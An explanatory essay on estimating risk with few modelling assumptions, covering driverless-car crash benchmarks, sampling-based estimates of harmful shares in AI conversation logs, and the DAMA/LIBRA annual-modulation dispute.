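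Researchers disagree about whether adjusting for time of day would make driverless cars look safer or less safe. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, a San Francisco study funded by California's Department of Motor Vehicles, argue that driving at night gives driverless cars an advantage because they meet fewer other road users. Waymo points out that people crash more per mile late at night, so an all-day benchmark would be too low for a fleet that operates then. Both could be right, since streets may be easier to drive at night even though the people on them are more often drunk or tired. Waymo's published benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data behind it are annual averages, and Teoh and colleagues do not adjust for it either. In their data, about 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark,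 compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, but without mileage by hour, this could be because Waymo's cars drive more at night or because they drive worse at night.

### Which cars and which drivers

Waymo compares its cars with passenger vehicles only. Teoh and colleagues include lorries and other vehicles because passenger vehicles account for more than 90% of urban miles. Even if the other vehicles drove 10% of the miles and crashed twice as often per mile, leaving them out would lower the reduction only from 68% to about 65%.

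The age of the human-driven cars in the comparison has a similarly modest effect, according to a study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo (Di Lillo et al., 2024). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. Those were reductions of 88% and 92% compared with all insured drivers in the same areas, and of 86% and 90% compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

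Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police, but they only count crashes after which someone sought payment from Waymo. There were also only two injury claims, so allowing for chance in that count alone, the 92% could be anything from about 71% to 99%. Chen and Shladover add that an earlier version of the study, covering 3.8 million miles, had to estimate how far insured people drove and combined San Francisco with Phoenix.

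Waymo's taxis might also be compared with human taxi drivers instead of everyone on the road. Chen and Shladover looked at early driverless trips by Waymo and by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. Waymo had 14 crashes in 995,000 miles, or 14.1 per million. Cruise had 44 in 727,000 miles, or 60.5 per million. The human benchmarks all come from ride-hail driving in San Francisco:

| Benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Cruise |
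|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's reports, 2020 | 15.5 | 9% lower | 3.9 times as high |
| University of Michigan study | 36.2 | 61% lower | 67% higher |
| Virginia Tech study | 50.5 | 72% lower | 20% higher |
| Cruise's published benchmark | 64.9 | 78% lower | 7% lower |

The same Cruise record could therefore look much worse than human driving or slightly better, depending on the benchmark. Cruise's benchmark combined the two university studies, and Chen and Shladover suspect that it counted some crashes twice. The Uber figure is probably too low, since drivers may not report minor crashes to the company. Chen and Shladover concluded that the samples were too small to show whether either system was safer than human drivers. Even Waymo's 14 crashes were compatible with a true rate anywhere from 8 to 24 crashes per million miles.

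All these benchmarks include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. They are the right comparison for estimating what happens when driverless taxis replace ordinary driving, but they don't show how the cars compare with a careful driver, which Waymo said in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) was the standard it wanted. Waymo has compared its system with a sober, attentive driver in specific traffic conflicts, but it can't calculate that driver's crash rate per mile because nobody records how many miles people drive attentively.

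A driverless car may crash with nobody in it to be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver. In Teoh and colleagues' main count, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles were empty. In Jang's comparison of crash types, 28% of the driverless crashes above a severity threshold involved an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones. The share was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. Empty cars are a real benefit if the aim is to estimate injuries on the road, but they bias an estimate of the driving system's skill.

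### Comparing crashes without counting miles

Because few operators publish their mileage, rate studies mostly cover Waymo. Jang avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crashes. For each type, the study divides its share of driverless crashes by its share of human crashes. In terms of rates,

ratio of shares = (driverless / human rate for that type) / (driverless / human rate for all crashes).

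The study compares each crash type's share of crashes, so miles driven cancel out and it can include every operator that files reports. Two types made up a clearly smaller share of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 than of crashes with human drivers. The share involving a turn across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to report.

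Jang does not use mileage, and so cannot estimate how often driverless cars crash. Suppose one type of crash makes up 0.4 times as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. Driverless cars would have 87% fewer crashes of that type per mile than human drivers if they crashed 68% less often overall, but just as many if they crashed 2.5 times as often overall.

Even the mix of crash types depends on choices about the data. Operators tow driverless cars that can't continue on their own, whether or not the damage is serious. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seemed to make up more than ten times as large a share of severe crashes as they do for human drivers. When only tows of the other vehicle counted, no reversing crashes qualified as severe. A language model sorted the crash reports into types, and its answers matched the structured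 data for about 74% of the crashes that Jang could check. Its errors seem to bias the results against the finding on single-vehicle crashes, so that finding is more secure than the one on turns. The finding on turns depends more on the sorting, because a check that used only the vehicles' recorded movements did not confirm it under every weighting of the human data.

Jang also estimates that driverless cars rear-end other vehicles 12 times for every 100 times that other drivers rear-end them. For human-driven cars, the two numbers are equal. The lower ratio is evidence of careful driving only if driverless cars don't provoke other drivers into hitting them, for example by braking abruptly. Teoh and colleagues' mileage data provide some evidence that they don't, since other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars. However, with 13 such crashes, the difference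 could be due to chance.

### Taking the record to another city

An insurer that covers driverless taxis in a new city has to set a price before any crashes have happened there. Jang's pricing paper tests how well the record from other cities would work as a basis for that price, using 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 and an estimated 116 million miles of driving. The crash rates per million miles were 2.90 in Phoenix, 6.98 in San Francisco, 7.23 in Los Angeles and 10.15 in Austin.

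A forecast for Phoenix based on pooled data from the other three cities would have been about 345 crashes, but there were 134. The same method would have predicted 38 for Austin, which had 74. Sampling error can't explain these misses. The pooled rate used to forecast Phoenix was 7.4, with a 95% interval of about 6.8 to 8.1.

Some of the difference between cities may not be real, however. Jang had no mileage by city for those months, so divided the total according to each city's share of all Waymo's driverless miles up to December 2025. This gives Phoenix, where the service began, too many recent miles. Waymo's newer totals imply that Phoenix had about 26% of the four cities' mileage in the first half of 2026, rather than Jang's 40%, and that Austin had 11% rather than 6%. With those shares, the rates would be about 4.5 in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 5.0 in Los Angeles and 5.7 in Austin.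 The true shares for the period probably lie between these two estimates, so pooling may be less misleading than it first appears.

Jang's preferred models allow the rate to differ between cities, and they predicted results for a city left out of the data much better than a single pooled rate did. One version also used maps, census data and human crash records to measure how similar the cities are, but this did not clearly improve the predictions. Jang estimates that detecting such a benefit would take data from about twelve cities, even if the measure of similarity were correct.

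The forecasts for new cities were very uncertain, with a 95% interval for Miami of 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. The central estimates were 0.68 for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, all far below the rate in any city Jang had observed. The published formula for new cities seems to leave out the effect of the software version. Including the effect of the dominant version would multiply the estimates by about six, which would put all three among the rates for the observed cities.

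It also isn't obvious what an analyst should carry over to a new city. She could assume that Waymo's injury rate will be the same, or that its percentage reduction will. In a city where people have 2 injury crashes per million miles, the first assumption predicts 0.67 for Waymo and the second predicts 0.36. Waymo's existing cities favour the first:

| City | Waymo | People | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
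| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less from city to city than the human rate does. Applying Phoenix's 71% reduction to San Francisco would have predicted about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, almost three times the actual rate. But the data cover only five cities, none of which gets much snow, so we can't tell from them whether Waymo's crash rate or its percentage reduction would hold in a northern winter. Waymo's record also can't be applied to other companies, as Cruise's crashes on the same San Francisco streets show.

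### What the benchmarks agree on

Police records, insurance claims and airbag data have different weaknesses, but all of them indicate that Waymo is much safer than average human driving. The true human injury rate would have to be less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate to cancel the 82% reduction in injuries. Leaving out the adjustment for unreported crashes lowers the estimate by much less than that. Unmeasured differences in the trips might explain some of the gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

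The studies are not fully independent, since they all use Waymo's mileage and often its crash reports. If Waymo overstated its miles by 10%, every rate based on them would be about 9% too low. Waymo's successive updates are even less independent. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% at 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles (Waymo and Waymo's *From the road*, 2026, for the earlier totals), but each update includes all the miles from the one before.

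In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". In the places where Waymo has operated, that seems fair for both crashes in general and injuries. We can be much more confident that the cars are safer there than about the exact percentage difference.

### Why fewer injuries do not settle the death rate

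Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result on deaths, and it publishes no separate count of fatal crashes. Minor collisions happen much more often, so their rate can be measured sooner, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explained when the company had driven 6.1 million test miles.

The published figures allow a rough comparison of fatal crash rates. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than its benchmark predicts. That is a difference of 55, which implies that it had about three such crashes. At most three were therefore fatal, unless there are others for which a police report is still pending. If all three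 were fatal, Waymo's rate would be half the human one, with a 95% interval from 90% lower to 47% higher. If none were fatal, the rule of three would put Waymo's rate at no more than about half the human one. Waymo's total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths.

Estimating the death rate of driverless cars from their injury record requires assuming that their injury crashes are no more likely to be fatal than human ones. In Teoh and colleagues' data, about one human injury crash in 69 killed someone. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but its death rate would still equal the human one if about one in 13 of its injury crashes were fatal. That seems unlikely, since its cars keep to speed limits and have no drunk drivers. Waymo also simulated its system in fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona.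 The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Those simulations can only repeat crashes that human drivers had, so they cannot include failures peculiar to driverless cars. In one such failure, in October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her along the road.

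## Can any estimate be free of modelling assumptions?

Nobody can observe how often human drivers would have crashed on the trips that Waymo's cars drove, so every estimate of the cars' safety advantage needs assumptions about those drivers. A developer that only wants to know what share of the conversations in a finished log were harmful can estimate it with almost no modelling assumptions.

### Random draws from a finished log

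Suppose a log holds 1,000,000 conversations. The developer uses a random number generator to pick 10,000 and gives these to reviewers who never make a mistake. They find ten harmful conversations. The harmful share of the sample is 0.1%, and the exact 95% interval for the harmful share of the whole log runs from about 0.048% to 0.184%.

The interval comes from counting and excludes any total that would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time. If the log contained 1,900 harmful conversations, a draw of 10,000 would include ten or fewer about 1.8% of the time, so 1,900 is too many. If it contained 400, a draw would include ten or more about 0.8% of the time, so 400 is too few. This leaves totals between about 480 and 1,840.

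These probabilities come from the random number generator, not from any theory of the AI system. The interval would still be valid if a single persistent user had produced all the harmful conversations, or if the system had got worse halfway through the month. Grouping by user can weaken the rule of three twentyfold, but it doesn't affect the validity of this interval, because the quantity being estimated is a property of a fixed list.

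*Boundaries of Statistical Inference* (2020) uses apples to explain random sampling. A shopper who judges a container by its top layer has to trust that the grocer mixed the apples and didn't put the best ones on top. A statistician can avoid relying on the grocer by using random numbers to pick apples from throughout the container.

The theory behind design-based inference goes back to Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). At the time, many statisticians thought that a carefully chosen sample was as good as a random one. The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to pick a sample of the 1921 census to keep before the original forms were destroyed. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample's averages matched the country's on seven characteristics, but the averages for other characteristics often did not match.

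Gini and Galvani's estimation method assumed a straight-line relationship between the characteristics they matched and the ones they wanted to estimate. Neyman plotted income against the birth rate, one of the seven matched characteristics, for the whole country and found that the relationship was far from straight. In a small artificial example, as he bent the relationship in steps, the error of one estimate from a deliberately chosen sample went from −0.14 to 2.00, while the error of the estimate he recommended for random samples stayed at −0.08. His main objection was that nobody could test the straight-line assumption without an extensive inquiry, which is what a sample is meant to avoid. Random sampling gives an interval with a known error rate "whatever the unknown properties of the population".

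A developer repeats the Italian approach when it picks a "typical" week of traffic, or builds a test set that matches its users' mix of languages and topics. The sample may resemble the log in every way the developer checked and still have a different harm rate.

### What if the random sample is unusual?

Rao (2018) recalls that textbooks of the 1950s stressed the "model free features" of random sampling. But some statisticians doubted that the analysis should also be based on the random draw. According to Valliant (2025), R. A. Fisher had already argued in the discussion of Neyman's paper that randomisation was good for designing a study but not for analysing it. From 1970 onwards, Richard Royall developed a full alternative to analysis based on randomisation.

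Valliant (2022) explains Royall's reasoning in *The Evolution of the Use of Models in Survey Sampling*. As an invented example, suppose the conversations in a log average 5.5 turns. Reviewers read 400 chosen at random and find a factual error in 80 of them, or 20%. By chance, the 400 average 5.7 turns. If longer conversations contain more errors, 20% is probably too high. The design-based method is right on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn, but the developer knows it drew one with longer conversations than average. Royall would treat the sample as fixed and use a model of how errors depend on length. If the chance of an error is proportional to length, the corrected estimate is 20% × 5.5/5.7, or 19.3%. The problem would be just as important in a larger sample, because the bias from an unbalanced sample and the standard error shrink at the same rate, with the square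 root of the sample size.

Morris Hansen, William Madow and Benjamin Tepping replied in 1983 with a simulation in which a slightly wrong model caused a substantial bias. The same can happen in the earlier invented log, where conversations of x turns had 45 + 10x flags per 100,000. Suppose an analyst believes that flags are proportional to length, so she reads only ten-turn conversations, where flags are most common. She finds 145 per 100,000, or 14.5 per turn, and multiplies by the average length of 5.5 turns to estimate about 80 for the whole log. The true figure is 100. Reading more ten-turn conversations would narrow her interval around 80 without revealing the mistake. The survey statistician Rao (2011) therefore warns, in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*, that small errors in a model can cause serious problems in large samples.

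Other statisticians criticised the 1983 simulation. Agencies also use models when the stakes of being wrong are low or there is no alternative. Valliant mentions a monthly US report on natural gas that surveys only about 220 large companies. These companies produce 85–90% of the gas in the 48 contiguous states, so even if the estimate for the remaining companies were wrong by a fifth, the total would be off by 3% at most. Rao considers models vital for small groups. If a random sample includes only twelve conversations in Icelandic, an estimate for Icelandic speakers has to use data from conversations in other languages.

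Many survey statisticians now combine the two approaches in what they call model-assisted estimation:

estimate = average prediction for all records + average prediction error in a random sample.

In the invented log, the analyst's model predicts an average of 80. A random sample would show that its predictions are about 20 too low, and adding that difference brings the estimate back to 100. Prediction-powered inference corrects the detector's predictions in the same way. Here too, a bad model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it in large samples.

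This seems the best answer to the dispute for anyone with a complete log. The developer can use what it knows about conversation length without assuming the model is correct. But the method still needs a random sample, and Valliant says Hansen's biggest fear about models was that people would stop taking random samples.

### What the random draw does not cover

Both sides of the dispute need models when there are problems the sampler doesn't control. Rao lists missing responses, measurement errors and gaps in coverage.

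Missing records, such as those of users who opted out of logging, leave a range of possible rates, and that range matters more when harm is rare. If users deleted 100 of the 10,000 sampled conversations and reviewers find ten harmful ones among the rest, the harmful share of the sample could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.1%. Losing that 1% of the sample adds more uncertainty than the random draw did. The same loss would hardly matter if the true share were around 30%.

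Label errors can also be larger than sampling error, especially when one person labels many records. US Census Bureau statisticians found that differences between interviewers caused large errors in the 1950 census figures for small areas. Partly for this reason, the 1960 census introduced forms that people filled in themselves and returned by mail. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis measured such errors by dividing a sample at random among interviewers and comparing their results. A developer could do the same with its reviewers. If one found harm in 0.2% of conversations and another in 0.05%, the difference would have to come from the reviewers or from chance.

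Next month's conversations also had no chance of being selected in the random draw, so a forecast still needs an assumption such as stationarity.

Even the sample may not be random in the way the theory assumes. Valliant describes a common practice he calls "pretend it's something else", in which samplers take, say, every hundredth record from a sorted list and analyse the result as if it were random. A developer that read the first conversation of every hour would do worse, because it would sample too many of the automated jobs that businesses schedule to start on the hour.

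### Why an average can be harder to bound than a share

The exact interval above was for a share of conversations. Expected harm is an average amount of damage, which raises a different problem even if the data are complete, correctly labelled and independent. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no useful confidence interval for an average is valid for every possible distribution. The result, as Romano and Wolf (2000) state it in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, is that if a method is certain to give a finite interval for even one distribution, then for any sample size there are other distributions for which its chance of containing the true average is arbitrarily close to zero.

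The proof works because a tiny change in a distribution can move its average a long way. *You can't estimate the mean*, a 2022 blog post, starts with a quantity that is always zero, then moves 0.001% of the probability to the value 10⁸⁵. The average rises from zero to 10⁸⁰, but 99% of samples of 1,000 will still contain only zeros.

Suppose that an AI system's conversations each cause one cent of damage on average, all of it from minor mistakes. A second system makes the same minor mistakes but also has a 1 in 10 billion chance per conversation of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, which adds $100 to its average. With 500 million conversations a year, the expected damage is $5 million for the first system and about $50 billion for the second. Yet there is a 95% chance that the second system would get through the year without a disaster, and its records would then look just like the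 first system's. The same argument would apply to a hundred times as many records if the disaster were a hundred times rarer and cost a hundred times more.

*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) applies the theorem to quantities that can't be negative, such as damage. An analyst can put a lower bound on the average of such a quantity, but not a useful upper bound, which is the one that matters for safety.

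The analyst can get an upper bound if she assumes a limit on the worst damage that one conversation can do. Suppose that a million independent conversations caused no damage at all. By the rule of three, the chance of damage is at most 3 in a million, so the average damage is at most 3 in a million times the limit:

| Assumed limit per conversation | Upper bound on average damage | For 500 million conversations |
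|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0.03 | $15 million |
| $1 million | $3 | $1.5 billion |
| $1 billion | $3,000 | $1.5 trillion |

The bound is proportional to the limit, and the limit can't be determined from the records. Davidson (2010), in *Statistical Inference in the Presence of Heavy Tails*, makes a similar point about incomes. There must be some highest possible income because the Earth is finite, but the analyst still needs a number, either for the limit itself or for how quickly the chance of extreme values falls off. The straight lines used to forecast rare AI failures are assumptions about how quickly that chance falls off.

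Sometimes the limit on losses is known. An insurer that has agreed to pay at most $1 million per claim can use that figure for its own losses, but not for everyone's. Romano and Wolf show how to use a known limit to build an interval that is valid for every distribution within that limit and, in large samples, about as narrow as the usual approximate one. An earlier valid method could need nearly six times as many observations to be as precise.

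The theorem doesn't affect frequencies such as the harmful share, because each conversation counts as either 0 or 1, which sets a known limit. This is a good reason to report a frequency even when people would rather know the expected damage. Estimating the median instead of the average, as the blog post suggests, won't help here, since the median conversation presumably does no damage.

Random sampling from a finished log doesn't solve the problem either. If one conversation in a log of a million caused half of all the damage, a random sample of 10,000 would miss it 99% of the time. Neyman's intervals for averages require samples large enough for the estimates to follow a bell curve, and more uneven populations need larger samples. Rao defends the design-based approach but accepts that the structure of the population matters for this reason.

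### Two systems with the same log

In the example of the trillion-dollar disaster, more data would eventually help because the disaster would happen at some point. But some differences between AI systems will never appear in the logs, however long the developer collects data under the same conditions.

Suppose system A fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations, at random. System B does the same, except that it fails every time if someone has connected it to a payment service. Nobody has done this yet. Any log that system A could have produced up to now, system B could have produced with exactly the same probability. By Bayes' rule,

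P(A | log) / P(B | log) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(log | A) / P(log | B)].

The last ratio is 1 for every possible log, so the analyst's relative confidence in the two systems doesn't change, however many conversations the log contains. No statistical test can do better, because any test would give each result with the same probability for both systems. Philosophers call such hypotheses observationally equivalent, though here they are equivalent only for the data collected so far, which is all the analyst has.

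Suppose the developer adds payments next month and expects 10 million conversations, a million of which will use the new feature. System A would fail about 1,000 times and system B about a million times. If the analyst gives system B a 1% chance, she should expect about 11,000 failures. If she gives it a one-in-a-million chance, she should expect about 1,001. Both forecasts fit the log, and they differ only because of what she believed before she looked at it.

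The payment failures would come as a surprise even if the developer never changed System B. Many programs written before 2000 stored only the last two digits of the year. Until they had to handle dates from 2000 onwards, their records could look just like those of programs that stored all four digits.

This argument gives no reason to think that system B is likely, and it could be made against any prediction based on past experience. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that past experience can't by itself prove anything about the future. People still have good reasons to expect the sun to rise because they know a lot about how the solar system works, just as Deming's engineers knew enough about railways to trust their figures for iron ore. Developers know much less about how their AI systems will behave in new conditions, and they keep creating new conditions by adding tools.

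Someone might also prefer system A because it is simpler. That is often sensible, but it is a prior belief rather than a finding from the log. Evidence from outside the log is more useful. Programmers found the two-digit years by reading code and setting clocks forward. Similarly, the developer can test its system with a payment service before customers connect the two. Such tests can cover any condition that the developer thinks of and can reproduce, but not conditions that nobody has thought of.

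### Are the data themselves free of models?

Counting harmful conversations in a finished log avoids both problems. Some philosophers would still say that this count depends on models, because people made choices when producing the data.

Patrick Suppes argued in a 1962 paper, "Models of Data", that scientists compare their theories with a simplified and organised version of what happened, which he called a model of the data, rather than directly with experience. In one of his examples, a learning experiment, the experimenter records the subject's response on each trial and the reward or correction that followed, but leaves out the noise and smells in the room. Researchers then check whether the record meets statistical conditions, such as stationarity, before they use it to test a theory. Alisa Bokulich and Wendy Parker developed a related view in 2021. They argue that data represent parts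 of the world but don't simply mirror it, that people produce data in the course of an inquiry, and that we should judge data by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose.

A conversation log depends on choices an engineer made before any analyst saw it, such as when one conversation ends and another begins. Suppose the software starts a new record after 30 minutes of silence, which gives 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 of them harmful. If it waited a day instead, the same messages might make 700,000 conversations, 900 of them harmful, and the harm rate would rise from 0.10% to 0.13%. The engineer may also have decided not to store images, so a reply that looks harmless in the log could have been advice about a photograph of a wound.

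However, only some of these choices involve modelling assumptions in the sense that matters for a risk estimate, namely claims that could be false. The 30-minute rule is part of the definition of the target quantity, and the harm rate under that definition is 0.10%. The rule becomes an assumption when someone uses the figure for another purpose, such as estimating how many separate people or episodes were involved. The missing images require an assumption, because a reviewer who labels the reply harmless without seeing the photograph assumes that it wouldn't have changed her mind.

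An estimate can be almost free of modelling assumptions if its target is narrow enough, but hardly anyone wants to know only something that narrow. For example, an estimate that a particular group of reviewers would give a certain label to between 0.048% and 0.184% of the records in a file needs only a complete list of the records, a sound random draw and reviewers who label consistently.

### If everything depends on a model, does it matter?

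If every interesting estimate rests on assumptions, someone could object that pointing this out doesn't help anyone decide which estimates to trust, because the same complaint applies to all of them.

Some estimates depend on their assumptions much more than others, so the complaint that an estimate depends on modelling assumptions can be informative. In the invented examples, the interval for the past share is equally valid whether the failure rate was steady or doubled halfway through the month. Different assumptions about 100 deleted conversations move the estimate by up to one percentage point. Raising the limit on damage from $10,000 to $1 billion multiplies the upper bound on expected harm by 100,000. King and Zeng's measure of model dependence would give very different results for these three cases, and using it requires a critic to name a plausible alternative.

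Some assumptions are also easier to check than others. The developer can audit the code that drew the random sample. It can ask a random selection of the users who deleted conversations to let it read those conversations, and if they all agreed, it would no longer need an assumption about the rest. It can check next month whether the harm rate stayed the same, which is too late for this month's forecast but helps it decide how far to trust the next one. But only a disaster could directly test an assumed limit on the worst possible damage.

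Most checks add assumptions of their own. For example, asking users for permission works less well if those with the most to hide refuse. But if 90 of 100 users agree, the developer has to guess whether ten conversations are harmful instead of 100, and the range of possible harmful shares in the sample shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.1 percentage points.

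## What happened when other sciences claimed model-independent results?

A count from a finished log can be almost free of modelling assumptions because it covers only the records in the file. Researchers have claimed the same of much broader results. Survey statisticians, toxicologists and reactor engineers have all argued over such claims, but some of the longest disputes have been in physics, climate science and economics.

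### A yearly cycle under a mountain

Physicists think most of the matter in the universe is invisible "dark matter", which they know only from its gravity. If our galaxy sits in a cloud of dark matter particles, the Earth meets more of them in early June, when its motion around the Sun adds to the Sun's motion through the galaxy, and fewer in early December. The DAMA/LIBRA experiment looked for this cycle from 2003 to 2024. Under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, it used about 250 kg of sodium iodide crystals, which flash when a particle deposits energy in them.

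Bernabei, Belli and colleagues (2022) of the DAMA team report in *Dark Matter* that the rate of flashes has risen and fallen every year for 22 years, counting an earlier experiment, with a peak in late May. The amplitude is about 10 counts per day per tonne of crystal per keV (a unit of energy), around 1% of the total rate. It is 13.7 standard errors from zero, so chance can't explain it.

The team calls this result "model independent" because it relies on no assumption about what dark matter particles are or how they interact with the crystals. The team lists features that any dark matter signal should have. For example, the cycle should last a year, peak around 2 June and appear only at low energies. It should also appear only in events where a single crystal flashes, since a dark matter particle would hardly ever hit two.

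This strategy is sensible, but it leads to two separate claims, that the rate of flashes has a yearly cycle and that dark matter causes it. The second claim assumes that nothing else produces all the listed features. Even the first depends on how the team removed the background, since most flashes come from natural radioactivity.

### How a steady drift can look like a cycle

The DAMA team divided its data into periods of about a year, mostly starting around September, and subtracted the average rate for each period. Buttazzo, Panci and colleagues (2020) point out in *Annual modulations from secular variations* that this works only if the background is constant within each period.

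Suppose the background grows steadily by 12 counts a year and has no yearly cycle at all:

| Date | Rate | Average for the period | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 1,000 | 1,006 | −6 |
| 1 December | 1,003 | 1,006 | −3 |
| 1 March | 1,006 | 1,006 | 0 |
| 1 June | 1,009 | 1,006 | +3 |
| 31 August | 1,012 | 1,006 | +6 |
| 1 September, next period | 1,012 | 1,018 | −6 |

The subtraction turns a straight line into a sawtooth that repeats every year, which is hard to tell from a smooth wave when the data are noisy. If the background grows by B a year and each period lasts exactly a year, the best-fitting wave has an amplitude of B/π, or 3.8 in this example. The wave peaks three-quarters of the way through the period, at the beginning of June, when a dark matter signal should also peak.

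The background would have to grow by about 31 counts a year, or 3–5% of the total rate, to produce DAMA's amplitude of 10. Buttazzo and colleagues simulated data with this drift and no cycle, then analysed them as the DAMA team does, by subtracting yearly averages. They found a false cycle at 12.7 standard errors. It disappeared when they instead subtracted a straight line fitted to the whole period.

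They also fitted both shapes to DAMA's published results. Their measure of misfit, which should be close to 138 for a good fit, was 119 for a true cycle and 137 for a sawtooth. Both shapes fit acceptably, though the true cycle fits better. Buttazzo and colleagues concluded that drift was unlikely to explain the whole signal, but that they couldn't safely exclude it. A graph of the total rate over time could have settled the question, but the DAMA team had not published one.

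Bernabei and colleagues replied that radioactive background falls over time as the impurities decay. A falling background creates a false peak in December, so it would partly hide a real June signal. They also described several checks, such as repeating the analysis with a background that changes over time and looking for a false cycle at higher energies. They found no drift large enough to matter, though the higher-energy check would miss a drift confined to low energies. Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa (2026), in *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors*, note that outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the DAMA team has not released its data.

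In *An induced annual modulation signature in COSINE-100 data by DAMA/LIBRA's analysis method*, Adhikari, Carlin and colleagues (2022) applied DAMA's method to data from COSINE-100, a rival experiment in South Korea whose background clearly falls over time. They subtracted yearly averages from three years of data and got an amplitude of −44 ± 6, where the minus sign means that the cycle peaks in December. This false cycle was four times as large as the one DAMA reported. When they modelled the background as a smooth decay instead, the amplitude was 5 ± 6, which is consistent with no cycle.

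They then simulated DAMA/LIBRA, assuming that its crystals had the same mix of impurities as COSINE-100's cleanest one. The simulated cycle had an amplitude of −9.8 ± 0.8, the same size as DAMA's but with the opposite sign. The method can therefore produce a false cycle as large as the reported one, but the false cycle would peak in June, as DAMA's does, only if the background kept growing for two decades. Martinez and colleagues, who work on rival experiments, think such growth is hard to justify physically. The critics had shown that a "model independent" result depended on an assumption, but not that the assumption was false.

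### The same material in two other countries

A more direct test is to look for the cycle with the same material somewhere else. COSINE-100 did this until 2023. ANAIS-112, which has 112.5 kg of sodium iodide under the Spanish Pyrenees, did it until January 2026. Amaré, Apilluelo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a robust model-independent test of the DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal*, report ANAIS-112's first six years, and Martinez and colleagues give the combined result:

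| Experiment | Amplitude, 1–6 keV | Amplitude, 2–6 keV |
|---|---|---|
| DAMA | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 |
| ANAIS-112, six years | −0.4 ± 2.5 | 1.1 ± 2.5 |
| COSINE-100, 6.4 years | 1.7 ± 2.9 | 5.3 ± 3.1 |
| Both combined | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 2.1 |

The combined results disagree with DAMA's by 4.7 standard errors in the wider energy range and 3.5 in the narrower one. The disagreement has grown as data accumulated. With three years of data from each experiment, Carlin, Cho and colleagues (2025) had found 3.7 and 2.6 in *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112*.

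These tests also depend on models. ANAIS-112's crystals are less pure than DAMA's, so its team has to simulate how the impurities decay. The main analysis multiplies each crystal's simulated decay by an adjustable factor, which would be 1 if the simulation were exactly right. Eight of the nine crystals needed factors between 0.85 and 0.98, and the ninth needed 0.63. The crystals also produce more low-energy flashes than the simulation predicts, and Amaré and colleagues treat this excess as constant. They tested their method on 20,000 simulated experiments that contained DAMA's cycle, and it recovered the cycle without bias.

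The remaining dispute is about how different crystals respond. When a particle hits a nucleus, the nucleus produces less light than an electron with the same energy would, and physicists call the ratio of the two amounts of light the quenching factor. The DAMA team measured 0.30 for sodium in its crystals, while measurements on crystals like ANAIS-112's gave 0.21. If both are right, the two experiments would record the same collision at different energies. A sodium nucleus with 10 keV of energy would register as 3.0 keV in DAMA's crystals and 2.1 keV in ANAIS-112's.

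Amaré and colleagues allowed for this by comparing DAMA's 2–6 keV range with 1.3–4.0 keV in their own data. They still found no cycle, and their result disagreed with DAMA's by 4.2 standard errors. But converting the range this way assumes that the quenching factor is the same at all energies, and recent measurements suggest that sodium's quenching factor falls at low energies. Nobody knows whether the factor depends only on the material or also on how the crystal was grown. Bernabei and colleagues insist that DAMA's crystals are not the "same" as COSINE-100's, because the two sets were grown from different powders by different processes. Amaré and colleagues agree that the response of DAMA's crystals needs better measurement.

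Martinez and colleagues argue that quenching can't explain why neither experiment found a cycle anywhere between 1 and 6 keV. This seems right for most of that range. With the quenching factors above, DAMA's signal between 1 and 1.5 keV would fall below ANAIS-112's threshold, but the rest should still be visible.

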